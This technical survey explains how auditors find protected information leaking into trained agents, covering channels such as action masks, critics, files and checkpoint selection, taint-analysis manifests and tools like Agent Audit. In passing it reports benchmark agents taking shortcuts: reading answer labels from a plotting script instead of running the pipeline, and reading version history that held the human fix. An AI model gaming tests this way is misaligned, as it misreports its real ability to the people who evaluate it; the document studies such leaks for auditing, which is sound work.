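# Static and Runtime Detection of Information Leakage into Trained Agents

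## Leakage into a trained agent and five claims about it

Information leakage into a trained agent occurs when the agent gets information it should not have. A poker program might receive its opponent's cards along with its own, or a coding agent might come across the answers to its own test. The information can get in through what the agent observes, the signal that trains it, or the way its developers choose the final version. Leaks matter mainly because they raise the agent's score, and nobody can tell how much of that score reflects the skill the developers set out to train. Auditors search for leaks by reading source code, observing the agent as it runs, or both. The search is difficult largely because finding a possible route for a leak in the code proves little about what the finished agent does.

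### What an agent takes in

A trained agent is a program that chooses its actions with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The agent works inside an environment, such as a card game, a simulated robot or a computer with files and a command line. At each step, the network turns an observation from the environment into an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the result. In PettingZoo, a software library of environments for several agents, a single call returns the observation, the reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and a catch-all dictionary named "info".

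During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and release one of them as the agent. Agents built on language models are trained the same way, except that their networks first learn from a large amount of text.

An observation therefore holds facts about the present episode, such as the cards in this hand, while the weights hold patterns that were regular enough during training to affect them. Those effects remain after the rewards and data that caused them are gone. The weights cannot store an opponent's next card, because it changes with every deal, but they can store a fixed test answer.

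Permitted information is whatever the agent may observe or learn from, and protected information is whatever it should not have while it learns or acts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCC*, separate the two explicitly for Leduc poker, a miniature card game. Their policy (the part of the agent that picks actions) receives the public history, the player's own card and the legal actions. It does not receive the opponent's card or the exact values that a solver program computes afterwards. The designers decide which information is protected, and an auditor cannot recover that decision from code if they never wrote it down. Designers also sometimes permit information in training that they forbid in play.

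"Leakage" can also mean information flowing out of an agent, which is easy to confuse with information flowing in, such as an opponent's card in a poker program's input. Two papers study the outward kind. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) describes a privacy attack in which an outsider infers private facts about a trained agent's training from its actions. In its motivating example, a navigation agent had memorised its training map, and the layout could be worked out from the agent's best action at each location. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) examines language models playing The Chameleon, a board game in which players try to keep a secret from one of the group. The memorised map is also relevant to inward leakage because it shows that weights can store a particular fact from training.

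### The channels

A channel is a route by which information can reach the agent. The simplest is a field in the observation. In PettingZoo's version of Leduc poker, the observation is a row of numbers. The first three encode the player's own hand, the next three encode the public card, and the rest encode each side's chips. If a programmer mistakenly filled the first three from the opponent's hand, the agent would see the protected card, but the row's length and format would stay the same.

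Many environments send an action mask with the observation. OpenSpiel, a library of games for research, defines it as a binary vector with 1 for each legal action and 0 for each illegal one. A list of legal moves is itself information. *Problems with the EFG formalism* (2019), on the mathematical description of games with hidden information, builds this into its model by requiring that each player can deduce their own available actions. If the legality of a move depends on something hidden, the mask reveals information about it to the player. Sometimes this is an intended part of the game's rules, and the information is permitted.

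Rewards need more care because an ordinary poker reward necessarily depends on the opponent's cards. But suppose a developer adds a small bonus for raising when the opponent holds the weaker card, and gives it in the middle of the hand. Some networks take the previous reward as an input, so the bonus reveals to them that the opponent's card is weaker while they can still bet.

The actor is the network that chooses the agent's actions. The critic is a second network, used only during training, that estimates how well the agent is likely to do from its current situation. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gave the critic the full state of a simulator but gave the actor only camera images. Developers do this deliberately because it speeds up learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) attributes the gain, under simplifying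 assumptions, to removing errors that arise when different situations look the same to the agent.

Whether the extra information distorts what the actor learns depends on the design. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, note that a critic given only the state generally biases the updates to the actor's weights, and that adding the actor's memory to the critic's input removes the bias. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that in their framework the critic can take any signal that depends on the state and still give updates that are correct on average. In all these designs, the actor acts without the full state. A teacher network that receives the full state also influences the agent through the agent's weights, because the agent learns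 to copy the teacher's actions. An auditor should list both the critic's extra information and the teacher's, and the designers' rules determine whether either counts as a leak.

Error messages are easier to overlook. The *Simulator protocol* of Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator, distinguishes two kinds of rejected move. If the choice was simply invalid, the simulator reports this and requests another. If the attempt revealed something, such as a trapping effect that keeps the player's creature from leaving, the simulator also sends an updated request for the next decision. A program can thus learn something by submitting a move that might be rejected.

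Files are an obvious leakage channel for agents that work on a computer. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, examined transcripts, the step-by-step logs of agent runs, from several widely used tests. In one task from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the agent was told to run three scripts and report the labels on the resulting plot. It read the labels in the plotting script instead and never ran the pipeline. In SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, some agents accessed the project's later version history, which contained the human-written fix.

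A model can learn an answer from its training data before the test begins. In CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known security flaws, Mohl and colleagues found that a model used a program's secret key without taking any step that uncovered it, apparently from memory. The human grader was unsure whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge, which again depends on what the designers had chosen to allow.

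The last channel is the choice of checkpoint. A developer who saves fifty checkpoints, scores them all on the test and keeps the best has used the test results to choose the weights, even though no network received a test question. The best checkpoint's score will also be partly due to luck. Hu and colleagues guard against this by finalizing their choices on separate validation data before they run the solver-based evaluation of their trained checkpoints.

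### Reading the code and running the agent

A static audit examines code and configuration without running the agent. Its natural output is a source-level manifest, a versioned list of the channels into an agent and the protected information each could carry. The term is descriptive and does not refer to an established standard. Hu and colleagues use the similar phrase "source manifest" for a record that identifies an experiment's source files and settings. If the code that turns the game state into an observation changes, the record changes too, and they treat the next run as falling under a new contract. A source-level manifest needs the same strict versioning, because an edit to one function can open or close a channel.

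A runtime check runs the environment or the trained network and records what happens. It might log every value that reaches the network's input, or change an opponent's card and see whether anything on the agent's side changes. Reading a transcript afterward also counts as a runtime check, since someone had to run the agent to produce it. Mohl and colleagues observe that reviewing code and datasets catches some flaws in a test, but many others are hard to notice without the transcripts.

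### Five claims

"The agent has a leak" can mean at least five things, and they call for different evidence.

- Path: the code connects protected information to a channel. This is true if a reader can trace a chain of assignments and function calls from the protected value to something that the agent receives, or to something that trains or selects it.
- Delivery: the path runs in the configuration actually used. This is true if the value arrives under the settings, software versions and options of the real training run or evaluation.
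- Added information: the delivered value reveals something about the protected information that the permitted inputs do not. Write s for the protected information, x for everything the agent may know, and v for the delivered value. The claim is true if P(s | x, v) differs from P(s | x) for some combination that can occur, so that an ideal observer who already knew x would revise their beliefs about s on learning v.
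- Dependence: the trained network behaves differently because of the value. This is true through the inputs if a different v would change the network's probabilities of acting one way or another. It is true through the weights if training or selection without the leak would have produced a network that acts differently.
- Effect: the leak changes a reported score or conclusion. This is true if the same evaluation with the leak closed would give a different figure or verdict.

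It is tempting to treat these as one discovery at increasing levels of detail, but none of them follows automatically from the one before.

A path may depend on a debugging option that nobody switched on for the real run. Whether a mask reaches the network can also depend on where the environment puts it. PettingZoo's documentation describes masking as optional and says the mask can go in either the observation or the "info" dictionary. If a training program passes only the observation to its network, a mask in "info" never reaches the network, whatever that mask contains.

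Delivery can also be harmless. PettingZoo's *Tutorial* on action masking describes a chase on a seven-by-seven grid. A prisoner and a guard start in opposite corners, each with a mask of legal moves. Both observations already contain both positions, and the starting corners are the same in every game, so the starting masks add no information. An auditor who flagged the prisoner's mask because the guard receives the prisoner's position would have correctly identified a path and a delivery, but not a leak.

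A network does not necessarily use an informative input. Training may have stopped before the network learned the pattern, or the agent may have found a strategy in which the extra information is useless. Checking this requires the trained weights, which a static audit does not run. A network can also depend on an input without gaining any protected information from it, for example by relying heavily on a redundant field such as a mask that repeats the agent's own position.

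People most often overreach when they claim that a leak did or did not have an effect. Mohl and colleagues separate violations from their effects in their grading scale, which runs from 0 to 3. A grade of 2 marks a clear violation that does not appear to affect the test's validity, and only a 3 marks one that changes whether agents pass or fail. The CORE-Bench run with the labels in the plotting script received a 3.

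An unchanged score does not show that an agent is free of leakage. Hu and colleagues point out that final returns can match even when a hidden field has entered the policy's lookup. When they deliberately added the opponent's card to the lookup, the average return did change, but the statistical noise that their method is meant to reduce also appeared to fall by 36.8 per cent, so the leak would have looked like a success.

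### The hidden bit

We can distinguish the five claims with a toy game. The opponent holds a hidden bit set by a fair coin. The agent can guess 0, guess 1, or pass. A correct guess earns a reward, and a wrong guess or a pass earns nothing. The bit is protected, and the agent's observation contains no information about it.

The environment also returns a mask with one entry per action. The rules always allow all three actions, so the mask should always be (1, 1, 1). But the programmer, perhaps reusing a line from an older version of the game, computed the mask from the bit and marked passing as legal only when the bit is 1. The mask is therefore (1, 1, 0) when the bit is 0 and (1, 1, 1) when it is 1.

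A reader of that function can establish the path and see that the last entry of the mask equals the hidden bit, so the mask would add information if it reached the network. The reader does not yet know whether the training program feeds the mask to the network, uses it only to remove illegal actions after the network has ranked them, or discards it. They know even less about whether a particular checkpoint has learned to guess from the mask, or whether the agent's reported success rate would fall if someone corrected the line.

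## How a source-level manifest is built

In the hidden-bit game, a reader could find the faulty mask by looking at one short function. Real training code can run to thousands of lines, and a protected value may change its name several times before it reaches the agent. Auditors can track the value with taint analysis, a method from computer security. They mark a value as tainted where it enters the program, mark everything the program computes from it, and check whether any marked value reaches a place it should not.

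*Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) gives a typical rule from ordinary software, that data from a user's input must never reach a log. The source is where the tainted data starts, and the sink is where it must not go. In a source-level manifest, the sources are the variables that hold protected information, and the sinks are the points where data enters the agent or its training.

### Sources and sinks

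The auditor starts by turning the designers' decision about what to protect into a list of variables, which is often longer than it first appears. A poker program may store the opponent's card in the opponent's hand and in a full copy of the game state kept for replays, and the card can also be worked out from the list of undealt cards. The random seed belongs on the list too, because anyone with the seed and the dealing code can reproduce the deal. This kind of analysis determines whether values from "selected sources" may reach sensitive operations (*Beyond Predefined Sinks*, 2026), so it will not report on any variable left off the list.

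The auditor then lists the sinks, which are the lines of code that implement each channel into the agent. They include the statement that returns the observation, the call that adds a reward to the training data, the command that writes a file into the agent's working directory, and the comparison that picks the best checkpoint. The auditor also lists the critic's and the teacher's inputs.

One value can reach two sinks, and each sink needs its own manifest entry. Suppose the program in the hidden-bit game never shows the mask to the network and uses it only to remove illegal actions after the network has ranked them. A network that always ranks "pass" first and "guess 0" second would then pass when the bit is 1 and correctly guess 0 when the bit is 0. The agent's action depends on the hidden bit even though the network received no information about it. The agent gains no advantage in this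 game, since always guessing 0 also wins half the time. An auditor who listed only the network's input as a sink would miss this dependence.

Most recent taint tools for language-model agents address security, and their lists of sources and sinks are of little use here. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as a tool that may return attacker-controlled text, such as a web search, and a sink as a tool that can cause harm, such as one that sends email. The model is in the middle of that path, whereas in a leakage audit it is at the end.

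### The graph

Once the auditor has both lists, they build a data-flow graph, usually with an analysis program. Each node is a value in the code, and an arrow runs from each value to every value computed from it. The security question then becomes one of reachability, meaning whether you can get from the source to the sink by following the arrows, as Xi, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information flow based defensive chain for data leakage detection and prevention*, a survey of work on phone and smart-home apps. They also point out that the main advantage of analyzing the code without running it is that static analysis can cover every path through the program, while a single run shows only the path taken.

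Drawing the arrows correctly is the hard part. The game may set the bit in one function and read it in another, so the graph has to cross function boundaries. Two names may also refer to the same object in memory, so a change made under one name is visible under the other. To handle this, analysers first run pointer analysis, which finds the names that may refer to the same object.

Tracing a value through all the code of a numerical library is slow, so the analyser often relies on a summary of each library function that states which inputs can affect its output. A wrong summary can make the analyser miss a real path. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, a language model writes the summaries once, and a separate program rechecks each one after every change to the code. A manifest also has to be rechecked after every change.

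The analyser cannot trace some code at all. Xi and colleagues list code loaded at run time, functions selected by name at run time, and components compiled from another language. All of these are common in training software. For example, a configuration file may name the environment as a string, and the simulator may be a compiled file that a Python analyser cannot open. The auditor should record where the graph breaks off, because a reader may otherwise assume that a missing arrow means there is no leak.

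### Copies and branches

The analyser next attaches a label to each source and pushes the labels along the arrows. The simplest case is an explicit flow, in which the program copies a protected value or calculates with it:

```
mask = [1, 1, 1]
mask[2] = bit
```

The last entry of the mask now holds the bit, so it receives the bit's label. But a programmer could produce exactly the same mask like this:

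```
mask = [1, 1, 0]
if bit == 1:
    mask[2] = 1
```

This is an implicit flow, because the bit affects the mask only by deciding whether the third line runs. The program writes only the constants 0 and 1, which carry no label, so an analyser that follows only assignments would report the mask as clean.

To catch this, the analyser needs a label for the current position in the program as well as labels for the values. When it enters a branch that depends on the bit, the position takes on the bit's label, and everything assigned inside the branch inherits it. The rule for a value *z* computed from *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

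L(*z*) = L(*y*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*y*ₙ) ∪ L(position)

where L is the set of protected variables that may have affected a value. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks a language-model agent's plan before the agent carries it out, uses a rule of this form. It treats each step as at least as confidential as the most sensitive thing that the step depends on, including the surrounding branch.

Branches also show why it helps to read code that did not run. When the bit is 0, the program skips the assignment, so a tool that labels values only as the program executes may label nothing, even though the unchanged 0 in the mask reveals the bit as surely as a 1 would. A static analyser examines both outcomes of the branch.

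The drawback is that labels spread very easily. For example, the end of a poker hand may depend on the players' cards. If the program starts the next hand inside a branch that checks for the end, the next hand inherits the previous hand's labels. Developers of taint tools often leave out implicit flows for this reason, and an auditor who uses such a tool should record the omission. Labels also don't measure how much information a value reveals. "Bit minus bit" is always zero, but it still carries the bit's label because the rule tracks what a value was computed from, not what anyone could learn from it.

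### A complete entry

Here are the relevant lines of the hidden-bit game, with invented file names and line numbers:

```
game.py
11   self.bit = coin_flip()
24   mask = [1, 1, 0]
25   if self.bit == 1:
26       mask[2] = 1
27   return mask

train.py
58   if config.mask_as_input:
59       net_input = join(observation, mask)
```

The auditor's entry for this path would look as follows.

| Field | Entry |
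|---|---|
| Protected information | The opponent's hidden bit |
| Source | `self.bit`, game.py line 11 |
| Sink | The network's input, train.py line 59 |
| Channel | Action mask, last element |
| Path | game.py 11, 25, 26, 27; train.py 59 |
| Type of flow | Implicit, through the branch on game.py line 25 |
| What the value could carry | The whole bit: the last element is 1 exactly when the bit is 1 |
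| Stage | Training and play |
| Commit | 4e1b7c2 |
| Configuration | `mask_as_input: true` in default.yaml |
| Removal step | None found on this path |
| Permitted by the designers? | No. The rules make all three actions legal at all times |
| Claims supported | Path. If the mask is delivered, it adds information |
| Not examined | Whether the real run used default.yaml unchanged; outside packages that might replace the mask; the trained weights; any reported score |

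The commit identifies one exact version of the code. Without it, the line numbers become unreliable as the code changes. The configuration matters because line 59 runs only when an option is switched on. The auditor can read the option in the file, but a developer may have overridden it on the command line for the real run, so the entry records a path by which information could reach the agent, but not whether it did.

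The removal step is for code written to take the information out, such as a wrapper that overwrites the mask with ones. When such a wrapper exists, it is better to keep the entry and cite the wrapper's line than to delete the entry, because a developer may apply the wrapper during evaluation but forget it during training, or later remove it without knowing its purpose. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* describes a security analyser that keeps similar records. For each sensitive operation, they list where the data came from, the local evidence for the dependency, and any "candidate guards", meaning checks that might block the flow.

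Auditors are most likely to skip the last field. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs language-model agents on a user's own machine, acknowledges that some of the facts an accurate audit needs are not in the source code. If the manifest has no place for such facts, readers will tend to assume that the auditor checked them and found nothing.

### Where the path reaches the network

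The example path stops at train.py line 59. In principle, the analyser could carry the label onward, since a network is also a piece of code. A typical layer computes each of its outputs as

*y*ⱼ = f(*w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ⱼₙ*x*ₙ + *b*ⱼ)

where the *x* are the inputs, the *w* and *b* are weights, and f is a fixed function. Every input appears in the formula for every output, so by the ordinary rule every output receives every input's label. Whether the mask really makes a difference depends on the weights, and these are numbers in a checkpoint file that training produced. The source code is identical for a network that ignores the mask and for one that bases every guess on it.

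Loading the checkpoint would not make the method work. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, and an input's influence can cancel out over several layers or be too small to change any action. The weights also contain no branches or variable names that an analyser could read as program logic.

Security tools therefore treat the network as opaque and assume that its output could contain information from any of its inputs. *SPA* gives a language model's output the combined labels of everything that went into it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which tracks labels while an agent runs, never drops a label merely because the model appears not to have used that part of its input. This is sensible if the aim is to keep secrets, because a wrong guess about what the model used could release one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to language models mixing all their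 inputs, and lists separating them again as an open research problem.

For a manifest, the worst-case assumption is nearly useless. Once the label passes through the network, it covers every action. The actions change the environment, so the next observation carries the label too, and after a few steps almost everything carries it. *GIF* (2026) calls this overtaint and criticizes it for blocking useful information along with the harmful. In training, too, an update generally adjusts all the weights together, so a single tainted reward would permanently label the whole network. All these labels would be correct in that the protected value *may* have had an effect, but the auditor would record the same result for every network with the same inputs. This is the technical reason to stop the manifest at the network's inputs and at the points where data enters training.

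Researchers have proposed finer rules. *GIF* uses mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to measure how much a small change in the model's internal representation of an input affects the output. *Ghost in the Agent* passes a label on only if the earlier text causally contributed to the later text, and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. Both approaches require knowing what a particular trained model does with its input, which cannot be learned by reading the surrounding code.

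### Leaks in data-science notebooks

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a static leak detector for machine-learning code that predates the current wave of agents. The detector looks for test data that influences the training of a model. It works on Jupyter notebooks, documents in which data scientists write and run code in short blocks.

Their opening example shows how much one misplaced line can inflate a test score. The code generates 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns and randomly assigns each row one of two labels. There is nothing to learn, so a model should be right about half the time. But the code uses all the rows to pick the 25 columns that best match the labels, and only then splits the rows into training and test sets. The model scores 0.76 on the test set because the test labels influenced the choice of columns, even though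 no test row entered the training set.

A plain data-flow graph would flag far too much, because training and test data nearly always come from the same original table. Yang and colleagues sort the graph's arrows by what each operation does to the rows. A "map" operation, such as filling in a missing value with a fixed number, handles each row separately and is harmless. A "reduce" operation, such as taking an average or choosing columns, combines many rows and can carry information from one to another. A "duplicate" operation creates new rows from old ones. The researchers assigned these types by hand, using the documentation of five popular libraries.

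The analyser then looks for patterns in the graph. It reports preprocessing leakage if the training data contains the result of a reduce operation on data related to the test set, and overlap leakage if the two sets may share rows. It reports multi-test leakage if the notebook's author used every model's test data more than once. Multi-test leakage is similar to choosing a checkpoint by its test score.

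Several of the rules are judgement calls. The analyser assumes that a split produces separate sets unless it finds evidence to the contrary, so it would accept code that put the first 100 rows in one set and everything from row 50 onward in the other. It also ignores operations that filter out rows. Yang and colleagues admit that filtering can strictly count as leakage, but data scientists filter so often that warnings about it would be of little use.

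To measure accuracy, they labelled 100 random notebooks by hand and ran the tool on them. It worked on 94, and the other six had syntax errors. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, and missed 19. That is a precision of 97.6 per cent (the share of reports that were right) and a recall of 67.8 per cent (the share of real leaks that it found). They also give an overall accuracy of 92.9 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because each of the three leak types in each notebook counts as a separate case, and the right answer was "no leak" in 223 of the 282 cases.

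Six of the misses came from libraries that the researchers had not described to the tool, and three came from models that the notebook saved to a file and loaded again, which broke the graph. The researchers also had to correct their own labels in seven of the 100 notebooks after comparing them with the tool's results. In the wider collection, a preprocessing leak was on average 293 lines away from the training step it affected.

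The tool reported at least one leak in 29.6 per cent of that collection's 107,603 GitHub notebooks, and in 16.2 per cent of the tutorials among them. These rates don't measure how many results were invalid. Nobody checked the warnings individually, and when Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, accuracy often changed only slightly or not at all. They could not do this systematically because public notebooks are hard to rerun. The study is good evidence that leaky paths are common and that a machine can find most of them, but it contains very little evidence about their effects.

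Later work has mostly made the method easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) put leak detection into a plugin for the PyCharm code editor. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved it to another editor, improved the built-in repairs and added an option to have a language model write repairs instead. For multi-test leakage, the built-in repair inserts a placeholder where the programmer should load new test data, since no edit to the code can create an independent test set. Truong and colleagues did not remeasure detection accuracy and relied on the 2022 figures.

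*Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) summarises a 2024 analyser by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban, which tracks whether the data passed to training and testing is separate and untainted. The analyser found 30 real leaks in 2,088 notebooks with 94 per cent precision. Alturayeif and Hassine trained language models to classify code snippets as leaky or not. Their best approach reached an F-2 score of 0.72, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The counts from the 2022 study give the same score, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different test sets. The older method is clearly better for a manifest, because a classifier that returns "leaky" or "not leaky" gives the auditor no path to write down.

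### Agent Audit

In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) apply taint analysis to the software around language-model agents. Their tool detects security flaws in agent code, not leakage into training, but it automates most of the steps in building a manifest, and they tested it against a list of known answers.

Four scanners examine a project's Python code, stored passwords and keys, permissions, and settings for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The Python scanner first marks the sources, such as function parameters and text returned by a model. It then builds a data-flow graph, looks for steps that make the data safe, and searches for a route from a source to a dangerous operation, such as executing text as code. Each finding includes its location. The tool can export the results in SARIF, a standard file format for static analysis that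 code editors can display. An auditor could reasonably keep a leakage manifest in the same format.

The tool also gives each finding a confidence score. A finding inside a function that the model can call as a tool starts at 0.90, and one in an ordinary function starts at 0.55. If the scanner detects a step that makes the data safe, it multiplies the score by 0.20. A finding that began at 0.90 would fall to 0.18, which is below the 0.30 cut-off, so the tool would suppress it unless another adjustment raised the score. This greatly reduces noise for developers, but a leakage audit should not copy it, because the paths that someone has tried to close are among those most worth rechecking after the code changes.

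Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 code samples in which experts had annotated 42 vulnerabilities, and counted a finding as correct if it matched the file and line. Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95 per cent and a precision of 87 per cent. Two general-purpose scanners raised no false alarms, but Semgrep found only 10 vulnerabilities and Bandit 11. The published counts for Bandit add up to only 37 vulnerabilities, so its recall is not strictly comparable. Much of the gap reflects coverage, as ten of the 42 vulnerabilities were in Model Context Protocol settings, for which Semgrep had no rules.

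These are good results, but they come from a small benchmark designed by the tool's own developers. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Audit on two real agent projects and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed three vulnerabilities in Aider, a coding assistant, and none in Langflow, a program for building agents. The false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which the tool had reported as exposed credentials. Lv and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, and they applied a stricter test, asking whether a flaw mattered when the agent ran and not just whether the tool had flagged the right line. Even so, the gap between the two sets of results is large, and it matches the difference between finding a path in the code and showing that information reaches the agent through it in practice. USC's *agent audit* project page itself presents the static checks as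 a complement to auditing an agent as it runs.

To use Agent Audit for leakage, an auditor would have to replace its sources and sinks. Even then, its taint analysis only tracks data within single functions. In the hidden-bit game, it could connect the bit to the mask inside the function that builds the mask, but it would stop tracking the mask when that function returned, before the mask reached the network.

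## False alarms and missed leaks in static audits

A static audit can report a leak that does not exist or miss a real one. Agent Audit raised false alarms over dummy keys, and the notebook analyser missed about a third of the leaks in its labelled sample.

Reducing false alarms usually increases missed leaks, and vice versa. An analyser often cannot work out what a line of code does. If it treats such lines as passing protected information along, it will raise false alarms, and if it treats them as safe, it will miss leaks. Better engineering can reduce the number of these lines but not eliminate them, because no analyser can work out what every line does in every program.

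### Paths that carry nothing

The simplest cause of a false alarm is dead code, which never runs. A lot of it accumulates in training code because developers write a new observation function and leave the old one in the file. An analyser that examines every function will also report any leak in the old one.

Security scanners that check only which library versions a project uses raise similar false alarms, because the project may never call the vulnerable part of the library. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that found a false-positive rate of 92.0 per cent for such scanning. Checking whether the project used the vulnerable functions removed 61.9 per cent of the false positives.

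Disabled options, such as a debugging mode that adds the opponent's cards to the observation, also cause false alarms. An analyser that ignores the configuration will report a leak in every audit, even if nobody ever trains with the mode on.

Sometimes the environment does return the protected value, but the program drops it before it reaches the network:

```
def observe(game, player):
    return {"hand": game.hands[player],
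            "replay": game.full_state()}

obs = observe(game, player)
net_input = encode(obs["hand"])
```

The dictionary includes the full state for a replay viewer, but only the player's own hand goes into the network. An analyser that gives the whole dictionary one label would mark everything read from it as tainted, including the hand, and would falsely report that the opponent's cards reach the network. Tracking each field separately fixes this, but `game.hands` is a list of everyone's cards, and an analyser that labels the list as a whole will still falsely report the opponent's hand.

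Whether a finding is a false alarm depends on what the auditor claimed. A manifest entry for the debugging mode is correct as a claim that a path exists, and becomes a false alarm only when someone takes it as evidence that information was delivered. The report about `game.hands` is wrong even as a claim that a path exists, because the program never passes the opponent's hand to the network.

### Words that look like answers

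Auditors also search code, data files and logs for suspicious words such as "answer" or "solution". A text search takes minutes to set up and needs no data-flow graph, but it also flags harmless uses of those words.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, report how badly a text search for leaks can perform. Their benchmark tests whether language models can build agents for businesses. A model interviews a simulated customer, writes an agent and submits it, and the researchers score the agent on cases that the model should not have seen. Before any scored run, they check each task for leaks with a program that searches for telltale strings in a snapshot of the files the model could open, the record of calls to the model, and the event log. The program searches records of a run rather than source code, but a text search of source code has the same weakness.

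The researchers deliberately tuned the program to over-trigger, and it produced 348 hits across the seven tasks. They read the hits in context and found no real leaks. The program had flagged the phrase "ground truth". Models in this benchmark often write their own practice tests while building an agent, and they used the phrase for cases they had invented.

An over-sensitive detector is still a reasonable first step if someone reads its hits, and 348 hits is only about 50 per task. But the raw count would have been a badly misleading measure of leakage. The detector would also miss any leak that contains none of the strings it searches for.

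A keyword list can flag harmless messages and miss real leaks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes training a model with help from information such as the correct tool calls. The researchers measure how often the model reveals this information by searching its messages for phrases such as "privileged information", "secret" and "hint". This search would count a harmless remark about a hint in a puzzle as a leak, but would miss a message that copied the correct tool calls without using any of the listed phrases. The measured rate fell slightly when the researchers penalised leakage during training, but the search cannot show whether the model revealed less or only used different words.

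### Leaks that the analyser cannot see

The following two lines contain a leak that an analyser could easily miss:

```
card = getattr(game, config.card_field)
net_input = encode(card)
```

The Python function `getattr` reads whichever part of the game the setting names. Suppose the configuration file sets it to `own_card`, so an auditor finds nothing wrong. A developer then launches training with the option `--card_field=opponent_card`, perhaps to see how well a player with perfect information would do, and leaves the option in the launch script for the real run. The network now receives the protected card, although neither the source code nor the configuration file has changed since the audit.

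An analyser could allow for this by assuming that `getattr` might return any part of the game. It would then report a leak in every run, including the many that use the player's own card.

Code loaded at run time and compiled libraries also cause missed leaks, and these can lie well beyond the code that the analyser cannot read. If the analyser misses one arrow in the graph, it also misses everything that it could reach only through that arrow.

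Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski measured how often a static call graph wrongly marks functions as unreachable in two Python programs, asciinema and Sublist3r. They used an analysis tool called Joern to build the graph, which records which functions call which others, and listed the functions that appeared unreachable from the start of the program. Then they ran the programs. Any listed function that ran was an error, since it must have been reachable. In asciinema, 123 of 134 functions were listed as unreachable, and 113 of those ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 listed functions ran.

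Many of the missing arrows came from ordinary Python code. Sublist3r stores a list of classes, one for each search engine, and creates an object from each, so no class name appears in the call. A `with` statement calls functions whose names do not appear in the line, and reading an object's property can do the same. In asciinema, restoring four arrows made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

The researchers also tried a rule that changed "not reachable" to "unknown" when the graph around a function looked incomplete. It corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. But it did not correct the result for any of the five security warnings in functions that the graph wrongly showed as unreachable.

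The researchers chose two programs where Joern's call graph disagreed with one drawn by hand, so these error rates do not describe Python programs in general. They also traced calls rather than data, but the result still matters for a leakage audit because an analyser needs the call graph to follow a protected value from one function into another.

In *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection of runnable Python projects, 51 per cent of the calls observed while 39 projects ran were missing from the call graphs made by PyCG, a static tool. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, this was mostly because PyCG does not model calls on built-in types such as lists. A leakage analyser could fill much of that gap with summaries of what these calls do. It would need them because appending a card to a list is a normal way to build an observation.

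Running a program does not show which of its code is dead. The static call graphs in *DyPyBench* contained calls that never occurred in the runs, and for 79 per cent of these, neither the caller nor the called function appeared in the recorded calls. Those functions may be dead, or they may lack a test that exercises them.

A static audit would miss other leaks even with a perfect graph, because they depend on what the data means. For example, a trading agent that decides at noon might read a column called `price`. If the column holds the end-of-day price, the agent has information from the future, but nothing in the code shows when that price became known. Yang and colleagues excluded two such problems from their notebook analyser: features that accidentally give away the label, and random splits of data whose rows depend on each other, as in a time series.

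An analyser will not report a channel that nobody listed as a sink. In *AppSci-Bench*, the simulated customer writes a log called `events-usersim.jsonl`, and the model would know from the file's name alone that its customer is not a real person. The developers therefore give the model access to its own log files one by one and not to the whole folder. An auditor who listed only file contents as a channel would have missed the name. Similarly, someone who inspects only a language model's attention mask, which controls which parts of the text it can draw on, can overlook information that arrives by another route.

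*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model by reinforcement learning in many environments, reports that its developers first found many kinds of fault in rollouts rather than in code review. Information leaked through feedback text, metadata, error messages, files and version history. The developers fixed leaks of reference answers, grading criteria or hidden test names in 60 environment repositories.

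### File names in bug reports

Searching for the exact text of an answer can also mislead, though it seems safer than searching for words like "secret". Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran such a search on the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. An earlier study had found that models were better at naming the file needing repair on this benchmark than on other tasks. This might mean that they remembered the benchmark, but a model can also name the file without remembering it if the bug report already does so.

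The researchers paired 199 benchmark tasks with 199 controls, which were ordinary bug fixes from the same software projects, chosen to be similar in date, length and complexity. They searched each bug report for the full path or name of a file that the accepted fix changed. They found a match in 63 of the benchmark reports (31.7 per cent) and 57 of the control reports (28.6 per cent).

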